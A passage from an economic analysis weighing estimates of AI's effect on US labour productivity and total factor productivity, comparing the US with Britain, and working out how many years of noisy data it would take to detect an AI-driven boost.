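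The simulated 0.3% rise in GDP is too small to explain the 0.7-point pickup in productivity growth, from 1.5% to 2.2%. Because the extra spending began in mid-2024, the rise would add at most 0.13 points a year to growth in output per hour, and only if hours worked did not rise. The simulation leaves out any productivity benefit from the new capital itself. Some of that benefit may come at the expense of other industries, since private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24.

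Furman thinks efficiency gains among AI users are just beginning, and that the signs of them are "debatable and not large". His rough estimate in July, reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, was that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total to US labour productivity since 2019. Labour productivity rose by about 14% over that period, so AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the rise. If all 0.5 points came after ChatGPT's release, AI added about 0.14 points a year, or 0.1 points of TFP if capital grows in proportion to output. The Congressional Budget Office projects the same rate.

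Furman's forecast is much higher than his estimate of the past. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. If AI caused all of the increase, TFP growth would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, which matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate. He reasons that only about 10% of firms have learned to use AI well, while most have hardly started and some are losing productivity as they pay people to experiment. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is less hopeful. In the same article, he says that TFP did not drive the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and calculates that TFP has fallen in 2026.

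### A comparison with Britain

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British labour productivity grew by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as in the United States. Output rose by 2.0%, and the rest of the gain came from a 0.5% fall in hours. British output per hour is only 8.8% higher than in 2019, while American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, or about 17% in total.

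AI adoption is unlikely to explain the difference in productivity growth between Britain and the United States, because AI is nearly as common at British firms as at American ones in Yotzov and colleagues' survey. The British figures also depend on how statisticians count hours. They have just changed their method, and the old survey of workers recorded more hours and therefore slower productivity growth.

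### How long a gain would take to detect

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the difficulty of spotting a new trend "the recognition problem". He reports in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) that annual growth in US labour productivity has ranged from −2% to 7% and averaged just over 2%. When growth slowed in the early 1970s, the government's economists lowered their estimate of the trend only gradually, then cut it sharply in 1979.

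The same problem applies to TFP. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly figures for adjusted TFP growth in 2023 ranged from −1.63% to 4.99% at an annual rate. Together with the four recent quarters, they have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If quarters are independent, averaging four of them halves this, so growth in a typical year differs from its trend by about 1.25 points. This rough estimate uses only eight quarters, but its order of magnitude is reasonable.

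Over several years the ups and downs partly cancel, and the uncertainty in average growth falls to 1.25 ÷ √(number of years). By the usual standard, a boost from AI stands out once it is twice as large as this uncertainty:

years needed = (2 × 1.25 ÷ boost)²

It would take about 13 years to detect a boost of 0.7 points a year in the national productivity statistics, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast. Detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take nearly 1,300 years, because a boost one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect. Aghion and Bunel's estimate covers ten years, so the boost could end before it was detectable.

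The wait is thirteen years if economists know exactly how fast TFP would have grown without AI. If they estimate that rate from the previous 20 years, the wait rises to about 35 years. If they use only the 12 years from 2007 to 2019, no amount of later data would be enough, because the average for those years is too uncertain.

On the other hand, some of the variation reverses itself. If statisticians overstate output in one year and correct it in the next, growth looks too high and then too low, and the errors cancel in a long average. If all the variation were of this kind, the uncertainty would halve each time the number of years doubled, and detection would take about 4 years for a boost of 0.7 points and 36 for a boost of 0.07. The true waits probably fall between these and the longer ones. Businesses have used generative AI widely for about four years, so existing data could reveal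 a gain of 0.7 points only if all the variation reversed itself and the gain began immediately.

A very large effect, such as the 2.1 points a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would stand out much sooner, within about 18 months by either version of the calculation. Most of the gain in that scenario arrives after 2027, however.
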